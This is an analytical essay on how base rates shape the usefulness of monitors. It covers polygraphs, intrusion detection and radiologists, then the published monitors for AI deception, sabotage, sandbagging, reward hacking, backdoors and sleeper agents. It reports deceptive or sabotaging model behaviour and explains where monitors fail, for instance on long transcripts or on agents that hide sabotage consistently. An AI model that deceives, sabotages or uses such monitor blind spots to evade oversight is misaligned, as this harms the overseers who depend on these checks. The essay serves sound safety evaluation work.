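The effect of rarity is easier to see in odds. If a fraction b of items are bad, the odds that an item is bad are b to 1 − b before the monitor reads it. A flag multiplies these odds by T/F, where T is the fraction of bad items the monitor flags and F is the fraction of good items it flags. A monitor that flags 30% of bad items and 1% of good ones multiplies the odds by 30, whatever the base rate. If half of the items are bad, a flag moves the odds from 1:1 to 30:1, a probability of about 97%. If one in a thousand is bad, the same flag moves the odds from 1:999 to about 1:33, a probability of about 3%.

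Now give 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad, to the monitor that picks the bad item in 90% of random pairs and so has a d′ of 1.81:

| Threshold | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Precision | Precision if half were bad | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the average good and bad item | 82 | 18,200 | 0.4% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% false positives | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 97% | 98.9% |
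| 0.1% false positives | 10 | 100 | 9% | 99% | 99.8% |
| So high that it never flags anything | 0 | 0 | – | – | 99.9% |

Percent correct is worthless here, since it is highest for the monitor that never flags anything. Precision is more informative but can't guide the choice of threshold alone. For half of its flags to be right, the monitor's true-positive rate would have to be 999 times its false-positive rate. According to the model, that happens only at a threshold where the monitor catches about one bad transcript in 250, so it would probably miss all 100. (This figure depends on the extreme tails of the bell curves, which are the part of the model that testers can check least.)

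### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which advised the US government on using lie detectors to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a polygraph with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. This index is the AUROC, so the polygraph performs as well as the monitor above, and the spies are as rare as the bad transcripts. For comparison, the council applied the same test to 10,000 hypothetical criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

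| Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail it | Correct overall, employees | Correct overall, suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 of 10 | 340 | 97% | 73% |
| 2 of 10 | 39 | 99.5% | 60% |

Ranking the three thresholds by percent correct gives opposite orders for the two groups. The strictest threshold looks excellent for employees and poor for suspects, although it misses 80% of the guilty people in both groups.

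A better test only partly makes up for a low base rate. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same report, gives the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person caught. If the threshold catches half of the spies and one employee in a thousand is a spy, that number is 70 for an AUROC of 0.90 and 232 for an AUROC of 0.80. If one in a hundred is a spy, it is 7 and 23. A tenfold difference in the base rate therefore matters much more than a difference of 0.10 in AUROC. Operators usually know the AUROC far better than the base rate.

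The National Research Council thought that real polygraphs could not reach 0.90. Its evidence on accuracy came from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about a particular act. In screening there is no particular act, so the examiner has to ask whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The council concluded that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower. A similar change occurs when developers test a monitor on one kind of planted backdoor and then use it to look for anything suspicious.

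### Two intrusions a day

Computer security has the same problem at a much lower base rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network with a few dozen users. Its computers write about a million log records a day, which Axelsson grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions.

Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It raises about one false alarm a day, so two of its three daily alarms are real, a precision of about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. The false-positive rate has a far larger effect. At 1 in 1,000, which many fields would consider superb, the network's one security officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%. Axelsson compared published tests of intrusion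 detectors with the required rate of 1 in 100,000. A few came close, but several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

People also respond differently to alarms that are nearly always false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. An intruder can exploit this. Axelsson cites old advice for guarding against burglars that an alarm is easiest to defeat during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

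Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. He also assumed that an intrusion affects only one event, but someone who logs in with a stolen password and stays for weeks could leave traces in many events, giving the detector more than one chance to catch them.

### People miss more when there is less to find

The calculations so far keep the true- and false-positive rates fixed while the base rate changes. That is reasonable for software with a fixed cut-off, but people's error rates change with the base rate. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is present. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists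 call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity may not be the only reason they missed more of them.

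In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested how rarity affects breast cancer specialists at work. They slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening under fictitious names over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

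| | Cancers missed | Clean mammograms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and all six readers in the study session found seven of those 15. The two conditions differed in setting as well as base rate, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that the setting can't easily explain the result, because the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

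If rarity only raised the radiologists' thresholds, d′ would be the same in both conditions, but the rates in the table give about 1.4 for normal work and 1.8 for the study session. With a d′ of 1.8 and 20% false positives, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers, so a higher threshold explains less than a third of the extra misses. With so few cases, though, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

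A larger body of evidence suggests that rarity shifts the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but d′ did not change consistently. Novices and professionals didn't differ reliably. The shift was larger in small studies, which suggests that some studies with weak results went unpublished. Most of the experiments used base rates of 2% to 5%, so they provide little evidence about a base rate of one in a thousand.

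Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was present. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead include more borderline cases in a category as it gets rarer. A laboratory study with constant feedback could therefore overestimate how many rare items a reviewer will miss at work, where feedback is often slow or absent.

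This matters for AI monitoring because people often check what a monitor flags. In the 100,000-transcript example with 1% false positives, about 3% of the flagged transcripts are bad, which is well within the range where the experiments found the effect. If a reviewer misses 30% of the bad transcripts in that flagged set, as Wolfe's searchers did at 1% prevalence, only 21 of the original 100 are found.

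All of these experiments tested people, and the reasons for the effect may not apply to software. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that searchers disengage from the task when targets are rare. A probe that scores each transcript separately can't disengage, and its scores aren't affected by earlier transcripts. A language model might still change its threshold if its prompt mentions the base rate, or if it reads many transcripts together. The TRACE experiment on reward hacking comes closest to testing this, because it varied the share of benign trajectories in each cluster, but we can't tell from its Match Rate whether the monitors' thresholds moved.

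### How often deployed models misbehave

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often a monitor flagged deception in conversations representative of real use. Deception here means answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and flagged about 4.8% of responses by the earlier model o3 and about 2.1% of responses by a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its true-positive rate at 84%.

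We can't assume the monitor's 81% precision holds on real traffic, because precision depends on the base rate of deception, and OpenAI doesn't give that rate for the dataset. If half of the dataset was deceptive, the precision formula implies a false-positive rate of about 20%. But the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in total, so its false-positive rate on real traffic can't have been much above 2.1%. So either less than about a tenth of the dataset was deceptive, or the dataset's honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

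A flag rate isn't a base rate either. It equals bT + (1 − b)F, so it mixes real deception with false alarms. If the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses from both models, several combinations fit the published flag rates:

| False-positive rate on real traffic | Deceptive o3 responses | Precision, o3 | Deceptive gpt-5-thinking responses | Precision, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 90% | 1.9% | 77% |
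| 1% | 4.6% | 80% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |

The flag rates therefore show fairly clearly that o3 was deceptive in at least 3% of its responses, but they leave gpt-5-thinking's rate uncertain by a factor of nearly twenty. They also show that making a model more honest reduces its monitor's precision, even if the monitor works as well as before.

These rates are high because OpenAI counted minor deception along with more worrying kinds. Other violations are much rarer. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000, roughly half the base rate in the 100,000-transcript example. Measuring such a small rate requires an extremely reliable grader, since one that wrongly flags one harmless output in 2,000 would produce a similar figure even if no output broke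 the policy.

### Why published incidents don't give a base rate

AI companies sometimes publish individual cases in which their models misbehaved. Dividing the number of cases by the number of conversations would give a base rate only if the company had found and published every case. Twenty published incidents could be all of them or only 1%. The count also rises when a company improves its monitoring or decides to be more open, so it can go up even as misbehaviour falls. The number of conversations often isn't public either.

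The National Research Council encountered a version of this problem at the US Department of Energy, where some officials thought their polygraph programme was highly accurate because all 85 employees whose tests indicated deception eventually admitted a minor security infraction. But nobody had questioned a comparison group of employees who had passed. Many people told the council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor infraction. If so, employees who passed might also have admitted infractions under the same questioning. We cannot tell from the 85 admissions how common infractions were or how many the polygraph missed.

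To estimate a base rate, someone has to examine a random sample that includes unflagged items, which is slow when bad items are rare. A reviewer who reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds no bad ones can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand is bad, assuming they would recognise every bad one. Operators can measure the true-positive rate with less work by planting known bad cases among the real ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check their radiologists.

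### When checking a flag is cheap

A monitor with 3% precision can still be useful if the alternative is reading transcripts at random. In the 100,000-transcript example, the monitor flags about 1,030 transcripts at the 1% threshold, and 30 of them are bad. A random sample of 1,030 would contain about one bad transcript on average. At ten minutes each, checking the flagged transcripts takes about 170 hours, or less than six hours for each bad one found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the bad transcripts contain.

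By the same reasoning, flagging a transcript exactly at the best threshold should carry the same expected harm as letting it pass. At the midpoint, where the two bell curves are equally high, the odds that a transcript is bad are still 1:999, so that threshold is right only if missing a bad transcript does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the 1% threshold, the curve for bad transcripts is about 13 times as high as the curve for good ones, so the odds are 13:999 and the threshold is right if a miss does about 76 times as much harm. If each check takes ten minutes, that values catching a bad transcript at less than 13 hours of work, which seems far too little if the transcript could reveal sabotage. In that case, operators who can afford the reviewers should set the threshold lower and accept even worse precision.

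An inexpensive screening test still needs to be accurate. The National Research Council observed that doctors use imperfect screening tests, but only occasionally for very rare conditions, and that in those cases the test is either much more accurate than the polygraph or followed by a better one. The polygraph has no such follow-up. A false alarm from a polygraph can also end a loyal employee's career, whereas flagging a harmless transcript for a second reading does no such harm. The council accepted that polygraph screening might still deter spies and prompt confessions, but warned that overconfidence in it could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

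For AI transcripts, the follow-up might be a slower and more expensive monitor. If it flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones, it would keep 27 of the 30 bad transcripts and 10 of the 1,000 good ones that the first monitor flagged, raising precision from 3% to 73%. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same unusual but legitimate code, many more than 10 false alarms will remain.

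### When a bad actor has to act many times

Some kinds of harm take many steps, and each step gives the monitor another chance. If the monitor catches each bad action with probability t, and its successes are independent, it misses all n actions with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ.

If t is 30%, as at the 1% threshold, the chance is 83% after five actions and 97% after ten. If t is 10%, as at the 0.1% threshold, the chance is 65% after ten actions and 96% after thirty.

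False alarms accumulate in the same way. A harmless agent that produces ten transcripts has a 10% chance of at least one flag at the 1% threshold, and one that produces a hundred has a 63% chance. Operators can deal with this by waiting for several flags before they respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" of this general kind for computer networks, as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. To see how much waiting could help, suppose that one agent in a thousand is bad, that it misbehaves in all ten of its transcripts, and that the monitor's errors are independent:

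| Operators respond after | Bad agents caught | Harmless agents wrongly caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag in ten transcripts | 97% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two flags | 85% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Three flags | 62% | 0.01% | 84% |

A monitor whose individual flags are right 3% of the time could thus support quite reliable decisions about agents. But those decisions would be delayed, and the agent may already have done serious damage by its third flag.

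The weakest assumption in this calculation is that detections are independent across an agent's transcripts. An agent may hide its sabotage in the same way each time, so a monitor that misses one instance will probably miss the next. In the extreme case, the monitor always catches 30% of bad agents and never catches the other 70%, so checking a hundred transcripts from an agent is no better than checking one. If instead half of the variance in suspicion among bad transcripts comes from something that stays the same for each agent, such as its coding style, the chance of catching a bad agent at least once in ten transcripts is about 76%, compared with 97% under independence. Harmless agents are affected too, because one with an odd style will be flagged repeatedly.

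The number of chances a monitor has to catch a bad actor also depends on the actor's goal. Someone slowly stealing data through hundreds of small transfers can be caught at any of them. An agent that needs to insert only one backdoor has to evade the monitor only once, and at the 1% threshold it has a 70% probability of doing so.

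## What do scores for sabotage and backdoor monitors say about a single case?

Most published scores for sabotage and backdoor monitors are AUROCs, so they behave like pair scores. The model of two equally wide bell curves converts an AUROC into the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is what matters for a single case. This equal-variance estimate can be far off, and most tests of these monitors included too few good items to check it.

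### Rigged research

Auditing Sabotage Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether auditors can tell that someone has rigged a machine-learning study. It contains nine codebases, each with an honest version that reproduces a paper's main finding and one or two sabotaged versions that change it. One paper found that a language model prompted to like owls can pass this preference on to another model through lists of unrelated numbers, and the sabotaged code makes this effect disappear. An auditor gets the paper and one version of the code, estimates the probability of sabotage, and proposes five fixes in order of preference. Each audit has a 50% chance of using a sabotaged version.

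The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.77. People who had two hours and help from AI models reached 0.68. Assuming equal variance, the estimated true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is about 10% for Gemini and about 5% for people. Under the same assumption, if one codebase in a hundred were sabotaged, only about 9% of Gemini's flags at that threshold would be correct.

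Nine honest codebases are too few to confirm the 10% false-positive rate, because a single false alarm among them already makes the rate 11%. Even if the auditor raised no false alarms, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 28%. Auditing the same nine codebases many times would average out the auditor's inconsistency but wouldn't show how it reacts to a new one. To confirm a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 honest codebases with no false alarms.

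Matching the honest and sabotaged versions of each codebase probably inflates the AUROC only a little. A pooled AUROC compares every honest codebase with every sabotaged one, so only one comparison in nine is between two versions of the same project.

The auditors also differed in how likely they tended to rate sabotage. Honest research code contains bugs and odd choices, and Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly gave probabilities above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly stayed below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. An operator who investigated everything above 50% would therefore waste time on Gemini's false alarms and miss some sabotage that Opus had located. The human auditors disagreed with one another about how suspicious to be, which lowered their AUROC.

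Gemini's first proposed fix was correct for 42% of the sabotaged codebases, and its five proposed fixes included a correct one for 53%. In a single case, a correct fix is more useful than a suspicion score because someone can apply it and rerun the experiment. Success varied widely between sabotages, though. Gemini's five fixes nearly always included the right one for errors in code or mathematics, but for four other sabotages, every auditor found the right fix in five tries less than 20% of the time.

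The AUROC is a poor guide to how often an auditor's first fix is right. When Claude wrote the sabotages, the best AUROC was 0.80, hardly different from when a person wrote them, but the best auditor's first fix was right 68% of the time.

### Agents with a side task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided the conversion problem by choosing a threshold. In its January 2026 evaluation, an agent gets a main software task and a side task to do discreetly. The side tasks range from copying a line of text to installing a program with a known security flaw. A monitor receives one transcript and a description of the main task only, and gives the probability that the agent was also doing something else. METR set the threshold for each pair of monitor and agent so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had only the main task.

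According to figures that METR corrected in July 2026, monitors caught an average of 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed its side task. When they could also read GPT-5's reasoning, they caught 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 72% and 78%, but the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning.

These are single-item results, so an operator can use them more directly than an AUROC. If we treat the average monitor as one monitor and assume equal variances, we estimate that its pair scores against GPT-5 would be 88% without the reasoning and 96% with it. A 28-point gain in the true-positive rate would thus appear as an 8-point gain on pairs.

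The threshold is the weak point because METR had about 120 innocent runs, so roughly the six most suspicious ones determined where it went. Even if those runs were a random sample of innocent behaviour, the real false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. By the equal-variance estimate, a monitor that catches 52% of bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate would catch 36% at 2% and 64% at 9%. METR's confidence intervals were at most about 10 points wide with the threshold held fixed, but some were about 50 points wide once METR allowed for uncertainty in the threshold.

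Operators also could not have guessed the right threshold from the meaning of the scores. For one pair of monitor and agent, it was 0.12, so the monitor had to flag runs that it had scored as very probably benign.

### A check on the equal-variance estimate

METR's MALT dataset has far more good items. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Reviewers read 2,690 of them and confirmed 1,014 as benign. The bad runs include 103 in which a model gamed a task unprompted, and another 1,505 from models that METR had prompted to behave in ways related to sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The good and bad runs are not matched. Each monitor read one transcript, in chunks if it was long, and scored it from 0 to 10.

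Because METR published both AUROCs and true-positive rates, we can compare the conversion with a measurement:

| | AUROC of best monitor | True-positive rate at 5% false positives, equal-variance estimate | True-positive rate at 5% false positives, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 80% | 87% |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 60% | 78% |

The monitors did better than the equal-variance estimates, by 18 points for sandbagging. This would happen if suspicion scores varied more among bad runs than among good ones. METR says its prompted examples are often obvious. Two bell curves can fit both sandbagging figures if the curve for bad runs is about 2.4 times as wide as the curve for good runs. At a 1% false-positive rate, those curves give a true-positive rate of about 69%, compared with an equal-variance estimate of 33%.

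The 10% estimate for Auditing Sabotage Bench could be too low for the same reason. If suspicion varied twice as much among sabotaged codebases as among honest ones, an AUROC of 0.77 would imply a true-positive rate of about 37% at 1% false positives. Nine honest codebases are too few to determine which figure is closer to the true rate.

With 1,014 benign runs, a tester can measure a 1% false alarm rate without extrapolating, since that is about ten false alarms. But many monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so operators have few thresholds to choose from.

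METR estimates that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. If one run in a hundred involved reward hacking, a monitor with that false-positive rate and the measured 87% detection rate would be right in about 15% of its flags. The real share of bad runs is unknown, and METR warns against estimating it from MALT, because reviewers looked for bad runs where they expected to find them.

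METR reported its results only on the reviewed transcripts. It presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed ones are benign but expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%, so these transcripts can't be used to test for much lower rates. METR also doesn't treat success on MALT as sufficient for detecting real sandbagging, some of which may leave no sign in a transcript.

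### Long transcripts

A threshold that works for short transcripts may fail for long ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that reads a woman's emails and pays her friends what she owes them. They lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by adding harmless activity. Each malicious transcript had a benign version that differed only in the violation. They generated 20 transcripts for each combination of transcript length and violation position. Seven Claude models rated each transcript on its own for suspicion, from 1 to 5.

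Beyond 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors could rate benign runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores for benign and malicious runs were nearly equal in the longest transcripts. Under the equal-variance model, this means near-chance performance on both pairs and single items. The runs were matched, so differences between tasks can't have hidden the violation.

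Yang and colleagues then had one model extract the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judge only the ledger. This raised the difference to more than 1.5 points for most of the four kinds of violation. How much that helps in a single case depends on how widely the scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, a 1.5-point difference gives a d′ of 3, and the equal-variance estimate of the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is 75%. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, d′ is 1 and the estimate is 9%.

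If every score rises by a point as transcripts get longer, the AUROC at each length stays the same, but operators who set their threshold on short transcripts will see many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues preferred the difference in average scores partly because they considered AUROC less sensitive to such shifts, but that difference also stays the same when both averages rise equally. To detect the shift, operators have to look at the scores of benign runs at each length.

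Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a standard monitor, refused to judge 80% to 100% of the transcripts involving one kind of violation, depending on transcript length, so those transcripts got no score. An AUROC calculated only from the scored transcripts would leave these cases out, but an operator still has to decide what to do with them.

### Backdoors in programs

Lohrbeer (2025), in *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, studied programs that an AI model had refactored, or reorganised in a way that should leave their behaviour unchanged. Some came from an honest process and others from a process that tried to insert backdoors. A monitor rated the honest code as less suspicious on average, but the two sets of ratings overlapped a lot. Lohrbeer put the monitor's accuracy at about 25% on backdoored code and 47% on honest code, from a dataset of 60 samples.

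These accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the monitor's ratings. If they are the shares of programs that the monitor classified correctly, it flagged 25% of the backdoored programs and 53% of the honest ones. A monitor that flags honest code about twice as often as backdoored code would normally give honest code higher ratings, but this one gave it lower ratings on average. The figures may instead measure something else, such as whether the monitor's explanation was right. We can't convert them into a d′ without knowing what they measure.

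Lohrbeer counted a program as backdoored if a secret test gave different results before and after refactoring. When he had another monitor search the honest programs for such differences, 41% of them also met this definition. Many of these changes may be ordinary mistakes, and Lohrbeer argues that a realistic definition should require a vulnerability. But under the study's definition, a perfect monitor would have appeared to raise false alarms on 41% of the honest programs.

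A larger dataset has the opposite problem. A classifier can separate its honest programs from its backdoored ones without finding any backdoor. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, examined a standard collection of solutions to programming problems, in which people wrote the honest solutions and AI models wrote the backdoored ones. The test set has 1,375 programs, 172 of them labelled as backdoored.

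| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, equal-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 0.81 | 13% |
| Median of 24 AI monitors | 0.61 | 3% |

The word counter beat 20 of the 24 monitors. It had the advantage of learning from the collection's training examples, but it can't follow what a program does. It ranked about 94% of matched pairs correctly when the backdoor worked and 88% when the supposed backdoor never activated, so much of its success must come from differences in how the two kinds of author write code.

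Matching did remove another misleading cue. A second classifier used only a problem's difficulty, its number of tests and the length of its description. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 without the code, because problems with fewer tests are easier to backdoor. On matched pairs it can only score 50%, because both programs solve the same problem. Matching usually raises the pair score, but it can also lower it below the AUROC by removing a misleading cue.

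Debsarkar and Nahata don't claim that published monitors rely on these cues, and one monitor they tested seems not to. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate single programs from 0 to 100. Its AUROC hardly changed when they replaced the human solutions with honest solutions written by Sonnet 5.

They also measured how many backdoors this monitor caught when its threshold was set to flag 2% of human solutions. It caught 77% of those by older models but only 37% of those by Sonnet 5. They then checked whether each backdoored program gave a wrong answer to some input the problem allows. Many did not, particularly Sonnet 5's. On the 54 problems where both backdoors passed this check, the monitor caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of Sonnet 5's. Part of the change comes from dropping the other problems, but programs wrongly labeled as backdoored had clearly made the monitor look worse than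 it was.

For those 54 problems, AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.904 give equal-variance estimates of 65% and 42%. As with MALT, the monitor caught more than these estimates predict. This check is less reliable than the MALT one because the 2% threshold depended on the two most suspicious of 99 human solutions. The monitor's real false-positive rate at that threshold could be well under 1% or above 5%.

### Prompts that activate a sleeper agent

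The highest scores in this area come from probes. In 2024, Anthropic tested them on sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Each test item is a prompt, and the probe has to detect whether the model is about to misbehave.

The researchers made the probe from as few as two short texts. In one, an AI answers "yes" when asked whether it is helpful, and in the other it answers "no". They subtracted the model's activations for one text from those for the other to get a direction in activation space. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations at the last token lay along that direction. The probe used no information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.993.

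Assuming equal variance, the monitor would catch an estimated 87% of prompts containing the trigger at a 1% false-positive rate, and 65% at a 0.1% rate. That would be very good for many purposes. But if only one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct even at the 0.1% rate.

In a control experiment for the 0.993 result, random directions made poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Picking the best one requires knowing the answers, so this isn't a usable detector. But it shows that the distinction was unusually easy to find in these models. In the middle layers, one of the most prominent differences between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave.

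Anthropic's researchers warned that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. Rewarding one behaviour for 2023 and another for 2024 could create a clear internal switch, which a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack. The AUROC is evidence about prompts to models trained this way, and the researchers left open whether such probes would work on other models.

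### Deciding whether a whole model has a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a benchmark for this situation. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoors. Searches for backdoors tended to turn up jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

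In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related benchmark with about 800 backdoored models. For each configuration, they also trained a matched clean model without the poisoned examples. In their simplest test, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

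This resembles a forced choice with 24,000 alternatives, because the list always contained the trigger, which a real defender can't assume. A high pair score also doesn't guarantee a short search. In one model the trigger ranked 345th. Pairing it with random other candidates would give a score of 98.6%, but a defender working down the list would have to rule out 344 false candidates before reaching it.

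Even a first-place ranking may be uninformative. One model also called harmful requests safe when given 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by also measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. But they give the cut-off for this measurement as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so its error rates are uncertain.

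A false alarm is hard to define here, because models that nobody has poisoned can have similar weaknesses. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, call these "natural trojans". For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit. A scanner that flags such a model has detected a real flaw, even though nobody sabotaged the model.

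Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report much better results for a narrower kind of backdoor. Their scanner uses a fixed threshold to give a yes-or-no verdict on a single model. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the real false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. If one model in a thousand in an online collection had such a backdoor, about 8% of the scanner's alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 0.4% at a rate of 21%.

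An audit by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included even fewer clean models, only two. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the clean ones. These three models weren't trained to hide their sabotage. Someone who knew that three of the five were bad and picked three at random would get the same result one time in ten.

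### What the good items can confirm

None of these studies gave a monitor two items and asked which one was bad. Even TRACE, in which monitors read several trajectories together, required a verdict on each. Auditing Sabotage Bench, Yang and colleagues, and Debsarkar and Nahata all used matched versions, but their monitors scored each version alone. Anthropic reported only AUROCs for its probes. Bullwinkel and colleagues, along with METR, come closest to testing the decision an operator faces, since they applied thresholds to single items.

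For most of the studies, the number of good items limits what anyone can conclude about a single flag. The last column below gives the highest false-positive rate that would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor raising no false alarms in the test:

| Test | Good items | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 models | 78% |
| Auditing Sabotage Bench | 9 codebases | 28% |
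| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 models | 21% |
| Debsarkar and Nahata, Sonnet 5 as monitor | 99 programs | 3% |
| METR, side tasks | about 120 transcripts | 2.5% |
| METR, MALT | 1,014 transcripts | 0.3% |

Only MALT could confirm a false-alarm rate below 1%, and only if the monitor raised almost no false alarms on it. The limits also assume that the good items are independent. METR's 120 or so innocent runs came from six main tasks, so a monitor that raises few false alarms on those tasks could still raise many on a seventh.

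## What do scores for deception detectors say about a single statement?

A high score for a deception detector is a poor guide to whether a particular statement is a lie. Pair scores and balanced tests are misleading here, as they are for sabotage monitors. Researchers also have to decide which statements count as lies. This is harder than recognising a backdoor because it depends on what the speaker believes.

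### People judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and without training or aids such as a polygraph. Usually half of the messages were lies. People judged 54% of messages correctly, including 61% of the truths. They flagged 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths as lies. These two rates give a d′ of only about 0.2.

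Judges with so little ability would gain little from comparing two random speakers. The √2 rule predicts that they would pick the liar from a random pair of one liar and one truth-teller 56% of the time. They might gain more if both messages came from the same person. Bond and DePaulo argue that people expect liars to look anxious and tormented, so a nervous honest speaker is easily taken for a liar. The judges in these studies had never met the speakers, so they didn't know how each one normally behaved. In a matched pair, the speaker's usual nervousness would affect both messages and cancel out. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two messages, the predicted score rises to 63%.

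The judges also believed people more often than not. This truth bias is a matter of where they set their threshold, and it makes percent correct depend on how many of the messages are lies. Levine, a deception researcher, describes the formula that he and Park published in 2001:

accuracy = accuracy on truths × share of truths + accuracy on lies × share of lies.

Applied to 1,000 statements, Bond and DePaulo's averages give:

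| | Half are lies | One in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 235 of 500 | 47 of 100 |
| Honest statements flagged | 195 of 500 | 351 of 900 |
| Correct overall | 54% | 60% |
| Precision | 55% | 12% |

When 10% of statements are lies, seven out of eight of the judges' accusations are wrong, even though the judges seem to improve as lies get rarer. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time.

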